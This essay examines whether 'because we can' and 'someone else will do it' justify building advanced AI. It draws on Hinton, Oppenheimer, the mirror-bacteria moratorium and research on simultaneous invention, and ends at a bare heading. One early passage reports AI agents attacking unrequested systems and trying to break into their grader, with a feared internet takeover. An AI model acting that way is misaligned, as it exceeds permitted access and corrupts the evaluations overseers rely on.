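# Progress for its own sake, "because we can" and "someone else will do it" as reasons for building AI

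## Two common reasons for building AI, and the distinctions needed to judge them

People who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often say they do it because they can, or because someone else will if they don't. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, has given both reasons. In the 1970s he began working on neural networks, programs that learn from examples and loosely resemble the brain. Systems such as ChatGPT grew out of that research, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for it.

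After speaking at the Royal Society in London in 2015, Hinton talked with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian overheard them and reported the exchange in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Hinton did not expect such machines before 2070, and he thought political systems would use them to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This reminded Khatchadourian of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. Oppenheimer had said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works.

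Hinton gave the second reason eight years later, just after he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*.

Neither remark is a worked-out argument, and Hinton did not offer either as one. But other people in the field say much the same things, including some who are building systems they believe could kill everyone.

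### What the builders are making, and why they call it dangerous

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of their models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers by themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI as surpassing human ability in one domain after another. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. They expect it to lead past artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all mental work, to superintelligence, which would outdo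 even the most capable humans.

Amodei's September essay also describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

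The same month, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in public and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. The response from colleagues who stayed was unusual. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects further estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Hinton, up to 20 from Elon Musk, and 25 from Amodei. Hinton's figure is the chance of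 extinction, while Amodei's is the chance that things go "really, really badly". All of these figures are personal judgements that no one can check, though they come from people with commercial reasons to give lower ones.

People keep building AI despite the risk partly because of the hoped-for benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. But the risk falls on people who have no part in the decision, and in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) uses an example to show why that requires justification. A taxi carrying a family reaches a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, but any sane passenger would refuse because the jump has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

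Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, then lists three ways that releasing a powerful new AI model differs from jumping the bridge. Nobody knows the probability of disaster, the stakes are far larger, and the taxi driver at least asked first. He thinks all three strengthen the case for restraint. The point about stakes is less clear, because the possible good grows along with the possible harm, and a cure for most diseases is worth much more than five minutes. But a company that cites such a cure has accepted that it needs to justify its actions.

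### Four distinctions

People easily confuse predictions about technology with recommendations. The phrase "technological imperative" can mean either that people will build whatever they can or that they ought to. Bostrom was making a prediction, as a warning, when he wrote in the 1990s that if nobody can guarantee the safety of superior artificial minds, "they will probably be created nevertheless" (quoted in The New Yorker). Hinton was also predicting when he said, in the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), that there is little disagreement among leading researchers that machines smarter than people are coming, unless "we blow ourselves up" first. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, are making a recommendation when they write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that it is "imperative to continue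 building smarter AI", though they also call for limits.

Judging these reasons also requires distinguishing a justification, which shows that an act was right, from an excuse, which lessens the blame for a wrong act. Someone who screams at a colleague to get them out from under a falling shelf has a justification, but someone who does it after two nights without sleep has at best an excuse.

Hinton called his own line an excuse. When an interviewer asked him in December 2025 whether he felt responsible for the danger, he distinguished guilty regret, felt by people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong, from regret that comes with hindsight. He said he felt only the second kind, as Sun (2025) reports in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*. He had said much the same in Stockholm a year earlier, where rdnewsNOW quoted him as saying, "In the same circumstances, I would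 do the same again."

In the 2025 interview, Hinton gives two reasons for not feeling guilty. The first is that he expected AI to be mainly good and was not very aware of the risks. Ignorance can excuse him only for risks he didn't know about, and by 2015 he was already telling Bostrom that he expected political systems to abuse the technology, though he thought it was decades away. Employees of frontier developers in 2026 can make less use of this excuse, since so many of them describe the danger themselves. Hinton's second reason doesn't depend on what he knew. He said that his absence would have delayed things by perhaps "a week or two", while the absence of Newton or Einstein would have delayed them a lot.

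A reason can count in favour of an act without settling whether to do it. Low rent is a reason to take a flat, and it remains one even if the flat is damp and two hours from work, though it may then be more sensible to look elsewhere. Philosophers call such a reason *pro tanto* ("to that extent") and distinguish it from a verdict, which takes all the reasons into account. Hinton's "too sweet" is ambiguous in this respect. He may have meant that the pleasure of discovery outweighed the danger, which would be a verdict. Or he may have meant that he could not resist the pleasure, which would explain why he did the research but leave open whether he should have.

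The last distinction is between judging an act by its results, which moral philosophers call consequentialism, and judging it by duties, which they call deontology. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car for the weekend without asking and returns it clean, with a full tank. The results are harmless and even slightly good, but he violated a duty because the car was not his to take. Now suppose thieves would certainly have stolen the car that weekend if it had been there. A consequentialist would then judge his act more favourably, because what matters on that view is his counterfactual difference, the gap between what happened and what would have happened without him. The neighbour may be relieved but still feel that the man should have asked.

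Häggström tries both approaches on AI. For results, he supposes that releasing one model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Multiplying that by eight billion people gives

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 8{,}000$$

expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He does not treat the sum as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss leads to strange conclusions in other cases, and decision theorists have not agreed on what to do about it. Others who judge by results accept far higher risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his own limit at a 2 percent chance of extinction, on the ground that humanity faces other threats from which AI might save it. Häggström's caution is that a limit of this sort cannot apply afresh to each release. If every new model carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of getting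 through thirty-five of them would be slightly worse than even.

On duties, Häggström turns to consent. Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, so perhaps a company needs everyone's consent before it puts everyone at risk. But if every person on Earth had a veto, no large engineering project could go ahead, and with anything less, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström therefore gives up on individual consent and asks for democratic consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them, but he sees no such elections.

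### The two reasons as arguments

People who give either reason state only a premise, so turning it into an argument means writing down what they leave out. This takes the most work for "someone else will do it", because people use those words to make four different claims.

| Reason | Stated premise | Missing premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because we can | We are able to build this, and working out how would be a great discovery. | People ought to discover or make whatever they can. | We ought to build it. |
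| It is inevitable | Someone will build advanced AI whatever anybody now decides. | Nobody does wrong by bringing about what is certain to come. | Building it is not wrong. |
| I make no difference | If I stayed out, someone else would do my part at about the same time and with much the same result. | An act is wrong only if it leaves things worse than they would otherwise have been. | My taking part is not wrong. |
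| A worse builder would take my place | If I stayed out, someone less careful would build it instead. | A person may do a dangerous thing if that makes the danger as a whole smaller. | I may build it, and perhaps I ought to. |
| I must race to protect myself | If I slow down and my rivals do not, they will get ahead and I will be at their mercy. | My own protection justifies a risk to everyone else, and the rivals and I cannot agree to slow down together. | I must build it, and quickly. |

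The premise missing from "because we can" also has a weaker version, which is that being able to make a discovery counts in favour of making it. This version is easier to believe, but it supports only the conclusion that there is some reason to build AI.

The claim that a development is inevitable sounds like the claim that one person's choice makes no difference to it, but either can be true without the other. Hinton's remark about Newton and Einstein allows for discoveries that were bound to come but came much sooner because of one person. Conversely, one engineer's resignation may change nothing at a company of thousands, even though a mass resignation would stop the work. Coxon was addressing the inevitability claim when, in the post that Nolan quotes, he asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment "to call for different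 conditions".

The worse-builder claim, also called the worse-actor argument, conflicts with the claim to make no difference. Someone who says that a careless rival would take over is saying that it matters a great deal who builds, so they cannot consistently make both claims about the same piece of work. Yet people do move quickly from "it is inevitable" to "better us than them". In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email that their later court case made public, that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff are in the race on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, and Amodei defends building partly out of fear that authoritarian states would otherwise get there first. Marks says companies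 keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

A developer can make the last claim in the table without believing in its own virtue, as long as it has a rival and something to lose. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed at which AI capabilities advance, without stopping. The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), describes every company and every country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would let all frontier developers slow down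 together, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The must-race argument assumes that such a joint slowdown cannot be achieved.

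## Whether technical possibility is a reason to build

The best-known statement of the idea that people ought to build whatever they can comes from one of its critics, the Turkish-born economist Hasan Ozbekhan. He wrote *The triumph of technology* (1967), an essay subtitled "'Can' implies 'ought'", while he was director of planning at System Development Corporation, a military research group and software developer in California. According to the biographical note *Hasan Özbekhan*, he later helped to found the Club of Rome, which became famous for warning of limits to economic growth.

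The long-standing ethical principle that "ought implies can" means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a doctor is not to blame for failing to cure a patient whom no one could have cured. Ozbekhan's reversal, "can implies ought", would oblige the doctor to perform every operation she can. He thought planners made a similar mistake when they treated feasibility, a question about means, as if it settled what to aim at. In *The Triumph of Technology* he wants them to set their norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them.

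In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) uses the related phrase "technological imperative" in a different sense, for the things people must supply before a technology will work. Cars need roads, fuel and repair shops, so a society that has chosen cars has to provide them. Similarly, there was no shortage of donor hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them. Winner compares taking on a technology to having a child, because one decision commits people to a long series of others.

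An imperative of this kind helps explain why a company that has already decided to train frontier models also needs chips, data centres and power stations, but it is not a reason to train the models in the first place. In a note, Winner distinguishes his own usage from the view that "something ought to be done because it is technically possible to do so", as the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm put it in 1968. Winner calls that view "technomania".

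### Prediction, permission, temptation and duty

Someone who says that people build what they can may be making a prediction. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, thought that technical methods combine and multiply almost by themselves, so that anyone with the right training can take the next step and somebody will. Winner takes Ellul seriously but is suspicious of theories that treat technology as an evolving species. He says that these theorists start with categories that leave no room for free human agents and then conclude that such agents have disappeared.

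Whether people build nearly everything they can is a historical question. Even if they do, expecting a technology to be built is not a reason to help build it. If a house stands empty all winter, a burglar will probably get in, but that gives the neighbours no reason to burgle it themselves.

The prediction can also help make itself true. Hofmann's *When means become ends* (2006) describes how this happens in medicine and weapons research. People who believe that technology determines their choices stop assessing it, so they adopt more of it, and the growing amount of unassessed technology then seems to confirm that nobody was ever in control. Hofmann calls the appeal to a technological imperative an unjustified renunciation of responsibility, since people develop, sell, buy and use the technology at every stage. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen make a milder claim, which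 Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) applies to AI. They write that even if technology does not drive history, "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences".

"Because we can" can also express a permission to build whatever is possible unless someone has a good objection. Most inventors work under roughly this rule, and it is much easier to defend than a duty to build. But a permission is not a reason either. A man may paint his front door orange without asking anyone, even if it is a bad idea.

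Or the speaker may be confessing to a temptation. In November 1945, three months after the bombs fell on Japan, Oppenheimer told the scientists of Los Alamos that they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity". A scientist, he said, "cannot stop such a thing". Hinton's remark that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet" is similar. If scientists literally could not stop, that would excuse them, but it would not justify the work.

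The claim that whatever can be built will be built does not seem to be literally true. In 1974 an international group of molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments on DNA because they feared the dangers. They resumed in 1975, once they were satisfied with the safeguards. Winner is unimpressed, noting that it was the first such moratorium in memory. Still, it shows that people can stop for a year because of a danger, so the question becomes whether they should.

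### From "can" to "ought"

That leaves the claim that people have a duty to build what they can. Nobody holds it without qualification, because people can build a device for poisoning a city's water supply and no one thinks they ought to. A defender must mean something longer, such as this:

1. We can build this system.
2. The system would serve a certain purpose.
3. The purpose is worth pursuing.
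4. Building the system serves it better than anything else we could do with the same money and effort.
5. The harm and risk are not so great, or so unfairly spread, as to rule the system out.
6. So we ought to build it.

This is a respectable argument, and engineers often make it about bridges and vaccines. But the first premise now establishes only that the option is available. All the reasons for choosing it come from the later premises, which are also the ones people disagree about.

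Ilkka Niiniluoto, a Finnish philosopher of science, has a standard answer to the technological imperative. In *Assessing Value-Laden Technology*, Niiniluoto (2024) grants that technological development confronts people with what feel like orders. But each order, he says, depends on a premise about what is desirable, so people can always decline to follow it. He borrows the logical form from Georg Henrik von Wright, a philosopher who studied practical reasoning: if you want A, and you believe you are in situation B, you ought to do X. The order sounds absolute only because the speaker usually leaves out the first condition, that you want A. Science can establish that X leads to A in that situation, but not that you want A or should want it.

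The physicist and theologian Ian Barbour, in the Gifford Lectures' *Views of Technology*, quotes Samuel Florman, an American engineer who wrote in defence of his profession, as saying that "we have no choice but to press ahead". Florman's reasons appeal to values rather than to any necessity in technology itself. One is compassion, since he argues that turning away from technological change would mean accepting the world's present levels of hunger and disease. The other is "the human adventure", without which he says life would be dull. A reader can share both values and still doubt that every new machine serves them.

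Niiniluoto's reply is logically right, but it may make disobedience sound easier than it is, because some wants are very hard to give up. A city that depends on electric light, refrigeration and hospital equipment needs power stations, and Winner points out that its citizens will regard anyone who questions the power stations as malicious, stupid or mad. They could in theory stop wanting electricity, but the practical time to disobey was before they came to depend on it. This gives some urgency to questions about AI systems that few people yet rely on, and it means that a company cannot cite demands created by its own earlier decisions as proof that it had to make those decisions.

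Niiniluoto also has a formula for what an assessment of a technology should cover:

$$TA = 6E + S$$

TA stands for technology assessment. The six Es are effectiveness, economy, esthetics, ergonomics (the health of the user), ecology and ethics, and S is the effect on society. The letters aren't quantities that can be added, so the formula is really a checklist. It is useful here because someone who says "we can build it" has addressed effectiveness and perhaps cost, but none of the other items.

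There is a further difficulty, which would remain even if every possible invention were harmless. Possibilities exclude one another. A valley can hold a reservoir or a town, and the same chips cannot spend the same month training two different models. Let X and Y be two such projects, each possible alone but impossible together. If "can" implies "ought", we ought to do X and we ought to do Y. If we ought to do each of them, then presumably we ought to do both. And since "ought" implies "can", we must be able to do both:

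$$\text{can}(X),\ \text{can}(Y)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{ought}(X \text{ and } Y)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{can}(X \text{ and } Y)$$

But we began by supposing that we can't. So the rule contradicts itself in any world where time and materials are limited. It is especially awkward for AI. Engineers could perhaps build superintelligence, or build and run a chip-monitoring system that would prevent anyone from doing so, and the rule requires them to do both.

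A defender can make the weaker claim that each possibility gives us only a *pro tanto* reason to realise it, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, since such reasons, unlike duties, can conflict. Or the defender can say that we ought to realise the best of the possibilities. Both replies need an account of what makes one possibility better than another, and possibility itself can't provide it because all the options are possible.

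### A thing scientists decided not to make

Mirror bacteria are a good test of whether technical possibility is a reason to build, because the scientists best placed to work towards them have argued that nobody should. The molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of the reversed molecules, some of which chemists can already make.

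In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal Science, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems detect and destroy microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a microbe with reversed molecules might get past many of the defences of people, animals and plants at once. Most of the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would be unable to attack it, and it could feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness. If it escaped and multiplied, it might cause lethal infections across a large share of species, and nobody would be able to retrieve it. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe,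 and that funders refuse to support attempts.

Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself, but she gave the project up, even though she and her colleagues were still curious. A mirror cell might tell biologists a good deal about how life began and why it settled on one handedness. That was a real reason to make one, and the kind of reason behind "because we can", but the people who felt it most strongly judged that it was outweighed.

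The discussion since then has mostly been about where to stop. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to work this out, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Few people object to mirror molecules themselves, which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Intermediate steps are harder to judge. For example, a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help in making drugs but would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fear of mirror organisms, which are still a distant prospect, should not shut down research on the molecules.

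Mirror bacteria are a counterexample to the claim that people ought to make whatever they can. They are weaker evidence that AI developers could be persuaded to hold back, because no company had built its business on mirror bacteria, no army wanted them, and the scientists gave up only a possibility that was ten years off.

### Knowledge and achievement as ends

A better case for "because we can" appeals to what makes some possibilities so attractive, not to the fact that they are possible. Finding out how the world works, or doing something extremely difficult, may have what philosophers call final value, meaning that it is worth doing for its own sake.

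W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that knowledge is good in itself. He compared two worlds in which people are equally happy and virtuous, but in one of them they understand the laws of nature far better. Ross thought no one could doubt that this world is better. Someone who believes that only happiness matters will reply that we prefer it from habit, because in real life understanding brings medicines and warm houses, and it is hard to set this aside when comparing the two worlds. That may be part of the reason, but many people would also want to know how the universe began, even though they expect no practical benefit from the answer.

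Achievement needs a separate account, because a person can know something without having achieved anything. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford says that an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently brings about a result. Winning the lottery is not an achievement because the winner's skill did not produce the win. Tying one's shoes usually isn't one because it is easy. This account fits how scientists talk about their work, and it explains why a problem that everyone has failed to solve for fifty years attracts people who would find a merely useful problem boring.

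In his 1945 speech, Oppenheimer mentioned several motives for building the bomb, including fear that Germany would get it first, and he thought curiosity and a sense of adventure were proper motives too. But he gave most weight to the belief that it is good to find out how the world works. He said nobody can be a scientist without believing that knowledge of the world, "and the power which this gives", has intrinsic value for humanity, and without being "willing to take the consequences".

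The first of those phrases adds a claim about the value of power, which Ross's argument does not support because Ross compared worlds that differ in understanding. Whether power is valuable or harmful depends on what people do with it, and this power had just destroyed two cities. The second phrase leaves out who takes the consequences. Oppenheimer and his colleagues were willing to take them, but most of the people who bore them lived in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

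Nine years later, Oppenheimer described how the attraction had worked on him to a US government board that was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance. Winner quotes his testimony about the hydrogen bomb. When asked whether his doubts had grown as the weapon came to look more feasible, Oppenheimer said the opposite was true, at least about developing it, as distinct from using it. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and said one could argue "that you did not want it even if you could have it", but the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

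In 1949 Oppenheimer had chaired the committee of scientists that advised against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of its members, including Oppenheimer, had warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. A more elegant design does not answer that objection, and if anything makes it more pressing, because the weapon is more likely to work. Perhaps he also thought that if American physicists could find the design, Soviet ones could too, but that concern about rivals would apply equally to an ugly design. He seems to have let the pleasure of a "sweet" solution settle whether to build the bomb, though it was barely relevant to that question.

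### How much risk an end in itself can justify

None of this shows that final value counts for nothing when other people are at risk. Cities accept that a few workers may die building a concert hall or a large telescope, even though people use these mainly to hear music or discover things. The workers know the dangers and are paid, and everybody tries to prevent any deaths. A mountaineer may risk far more for a summit because she is risking her own life.

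The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, accepts that the main purpose of medical research is to produce new knowledge, but says that this purpose can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the individual research subject. Doctors adopted such rules after learning that investigators had harmed prisoners and patients in the pursuit of knowledge. If knowledge cannot justify overriding one unwilling patient, it is hard to see how it could justify a serious danger to everybody. A risk spread over billions of people does differ from an injury aimed at one, as defenders of AI may point out, but a risk of extinction is no smaller for each person because others share it.

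The appeal to knowledge also runs into trouble on its own terms, because dead people know nothing. Let V be the value of everything humanity would otherwise come to know and achieve, and let g be what a risky project would add. Suppose the project has a probability p of ending humanity, and all of this with it. Then, even for someone who cares about nothing except discovery, going ahead is worthwhile only if

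$$(1-p)(V+g) > V, \quad\text{that is,}\quad g > \frac{p}{1-p}\,V.$$

If a project has a 10 percent chance of ending all further discovery, which is below Hubinger's estimate for AI, it would have to add at least a ninth of everything people would ever have discovered without it to make up for that risk. No single discovery would add nearly that much, however appealing it is.

An AI system that itself makes discoveries might. This is the most serious reply, because such a system could speed up every science at once. But the reply defends building AI as a means to knowledge rather than for its own sake. It also compares building now with never building. If the alternative is to build the same system later and more safely, g is only the benefit of having the discoveries sooner.

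### Finding out and making

Another way to keep the value and reduce some of the danger is to separate discovering things from building them. Niiniluoto describes science as the pursuit of knowledge, judged by truth and evidence, and technology as the design of tools, judged by what is physically and economically possible and by what people want. A scientist may accept a theory without asking whether its truth would be good for anyone, but an engineer who accepts a design is helping to bring something into the world and can't set that question aside in the same way.

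Discovering what is possible has often been separate from building it for practical use. Winner describes how Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in ancient times but found no use for it except as a toy. Otto Hahn discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, but it took a huge industrial effort by other people to turn this into a bomb. When Hahn, then a prisoner of the Allies, heard about Hiroshima in 1945, he was so distressed that his fellow prisoners feared he would harm himself. Many people would feel that he was blaming himself for too much, partly because he had discovered fission but had not built the bomb.

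Hofmann adds a reason for treating the maker differently. A technology has a function, and people who make it endorse that function as worth having. Someone who builds a respirator supposes that it is good to be able to keep a patient breathing, and someone who builds a bacterial weapon supposes that it is good to be able to make enemies ill. An ultrasound machine's function is more open, since doctors can use its images for many ends. On this view, "I only wanted to see if it could be done" is never quite a complete description of making something, because the maker also chose what the technology would do.

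In machine learning, though, it is harder to separate finding out whether something is possible from building it. Researchers often cannot tell what a large model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then they have built it. So someone who wants to know whether a superintelligent machine is possible may feel that the only way to find out is to build one.

The biologists faced a similar problem and learned a surprising amount without making a mirror bacterium. They used existing knowledge of immunity, nutrition and ecology to work out what one would probably do, and wrote a long report on it. AI researchers can likewise study smaller models, examine the inner workings of existing ones, or test a system in isolation before anyone sells it. These methods leave some questions open, but a person who values knowledge for itself should welcome every answer that comes without the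 danger, and has much less reason to care whether the system reaches the market.

### Whose achievement it is when AI makes the discovery

There is something odd about building advanced AI for love of discovery, because the AI may then make the discoveries. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove. The resulting knowledge is no less true for having come from a machine, but whether the discovery is also a human achievement depends on which people one has in mind.

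On Bradford's account, someone who types a question and receives a proof has achieved very little, because the process was easy and her own competence did not produce the result. The engineers who built the system did something difficult, and their achievement may be very great. Mathematicians whose earlier ideas the system used share in that achievement. But the engineers did not solve the problem the way a mathematician would, and they may not understand the solution. The credit moves from the many people who might have worked on the problem to the few who built the system.

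Even the knowledge may be less valuable than it seems. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof needed a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Some mathematicians were unhappy with it, and William Thurston, a leading geometer, later explained that this had little to do with doubting the theorem. They wanted to understand why it was true, and they could not learn that from a long list of checked cases. If understanding is what has final value, as Ross's example suggests, then a proof that no person can follow has less of that value than one that people can learn and teach. An AI system that explains itself well would give people more understanding than the 1976 computer did.

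People also go on doing difficult things that machines do better. Chess has flourished since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and nobody thinks less of marathon runners because cars exist. So effort and skill would keep their value, but it is less clear that contributing would. A mathematician who spends ten years on an open problem hopes to give the world something it lacks, and she can't hope for this if a machine could solve the problem within hours. Building a machine that surpasses people at every kind of discovery would be a great achievement, but it might leave people few discoveries to make themselves. Anyone who cares about human achievement in general, rather than their own, has to count this as a loss.

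### The presumption in favour of inquiry

Defenders of free research have a better argument than any of these, and it relies on the permission described earlier, not on a duty to build. Nobody can say in advance which lines of research will prove useful, so people should be free to follow their curiosity, and anyone who wants to stop them should have to show why. This presumption, like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, assigns the burden of proof and can be overturned.

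There is plenty of support for treating technical possibility as a reason to build. Hofmann mentions three technologies on which people spent millions of dollars in the search for a medical use. Two came to little, but the third was magnetic resonance imaging, which is now widely used in hospitals. A committee that insisted on a clear purpose beforehand might have turned down all three. Authorities who decide what others may investigate also have a poor record, and Galileo's judges are the most famous example. Winner, who is no enthusiast, concedes that technology is most productive when nobody foresees or controls the full range of its results. He thinks a world in which inventions did only what their inventors intended would be much poorer, though he is disturbed by how readily people accept the bad surprises in exchange for the good ones.

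The weak point of this argument is that research can also bring bad surprises. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who defended the freedom of science all his life, told a story about a radio programme in January 1945. A listener asked him and Bertrand Russell what practical use the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. Seven months later the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima. Polanyi was right that the story shows nobody can steer research by its uses, but it shows equally well that nobody could have promised the research would be harmless.

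Usually this is tolerable because people can correct their mistakes. Barbour, in the Gifford Lectures, gives two examples where they discovered the harm uncomfortably late. Shipyard workers breathed asbestos in the early 1940s, and the many extra deaths did not become apparent until the late 1960s. No scientist foresaw that the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans would make a hole in the ozone layer. But in both cases people were still alive to discover the harm, and governments could then restrict the asbestos and phase out the chemicals.

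The case for free inquiry is largely a case for trial and error, so it is weakest where an error would be irreversible. It is weaker still if the people at risk have not agreed to the risk, and if there are safer ways to learn the same thing. Making mirror bacteria meets all of these conditions. The scientists who described the danger explained in detail how it would come about and had a professional interest in concluding the opposite, which makes their warning more credible. They therefore reversed the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to make a mirror bacterium must first show that it would be safe.

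Most AI research does not meet these conditions. A hospital that trains a model to read X-rays can make serious mistakes, but it can notice them and stop, so the presumption still applies. The attempt to build superintelligence is different, because many of the people making it say that it could kill everyone. A defender may answer that their figures are guesses, and that nobody has described a route to disaster in nearly as much detail as the mirror-life report. That is a fair complaint, but it is much weaker when the guesses come from the builders themselves than it would be against a lone critic who wanted to ban a harmless-looking line of work. The builders' own doubts about safety are enough to lose them the benefit of the doubt, even without proof that their system would be dangerous. They now have to show that the danger is small enough.

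## Whether someone else would in fact build it

A company that cannot show that the danger is small can still argue that holding back would achieve nothing, because someone else would build the same system. Whether someone else would is a factual question, which people often answer without looking for evidence. It is separate from the moral question of whether the company's own work would then be permissible.

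### Eventually, about as soon, or in the same form

Suppose a developer would finish a system at date $T$, and someone else would finish one at date $T'$ if this developer didn't. People who call the system inevitable may mean only that it would arrive eventually. They may mean that the gap $T' - T$ is small. Or they may mean that the rival's system would also be much the same in the ways that matter, such as how well people can control it and who decides what it does.

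A developer who says that someone else will build it is defending a particular project in a particular year, so it isn't enough that someone would build it eventually. Every house falls down eventually, but that doesn't excuse a man who knocks one down tonight with a family inside. The developer's defence usually works only if someone else would build the system soon anyway, or if the rival's system would be no better. A distant but certain event can sometimes justify preparing now, because preparation takes time, as it does with flood defences, but preparing for AI is different from building it.

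People who agree that someone will eventually build advanced AI can still disagree about when and in what form. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, holds that nobody can prevent superintelligence but that governments could delay it to 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Amodei accepts that the timing can change a little, since he wants to pace the frontier, but he calls stopping or pausing "infeasible". He firmly rejects the claim that AI will take the same form whoever builds it, and writes that he founded Anthropic on the view that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

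### Simultaneous invention

The classic evidence for inevitability is that different people keep inventing the same thing. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. Kelly (2010), a technology writer, quotes their question about the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

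Later writers have added many cases of near-simultaneous invention. Brian Potter, in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, notes that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

A list like this can't show how often inventions are made independently by more than one person, because nobody listed the inventions that were made only once. For this reason, the economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* treats the famous pairs as a starting point. Lists also tend to obscure how much time passed between the discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail and found that only about a fifth had occurred within a year of one another, while about a third were ten or more years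 apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and almost nobody noticed until three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. His discovery was inevitable in the sense that others also made it, but they did so 34 years later.

Merton also stated the conditions more carefully than Ogburn and Thomas had. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. People can't easily unlearn the knowledge, but they do decide where to direct their attention and money. Merton's findings don't show that they have to work on any given problem.

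People who independently invent the same thing may also build different versions of it. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both applied for patents on the integrated circuit, the ancestor of today's chips, in 1959. Kilby had joined the parts of his first device by hand with fine wires, while Noyce laid the connections down on the silicon itself, which made mass production possible. Their versions differed mainly in how easy they were to manufacture, but different developers' versions of an AI system might differ in how likely they are to escape control.

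### How closely AI developers follow one another

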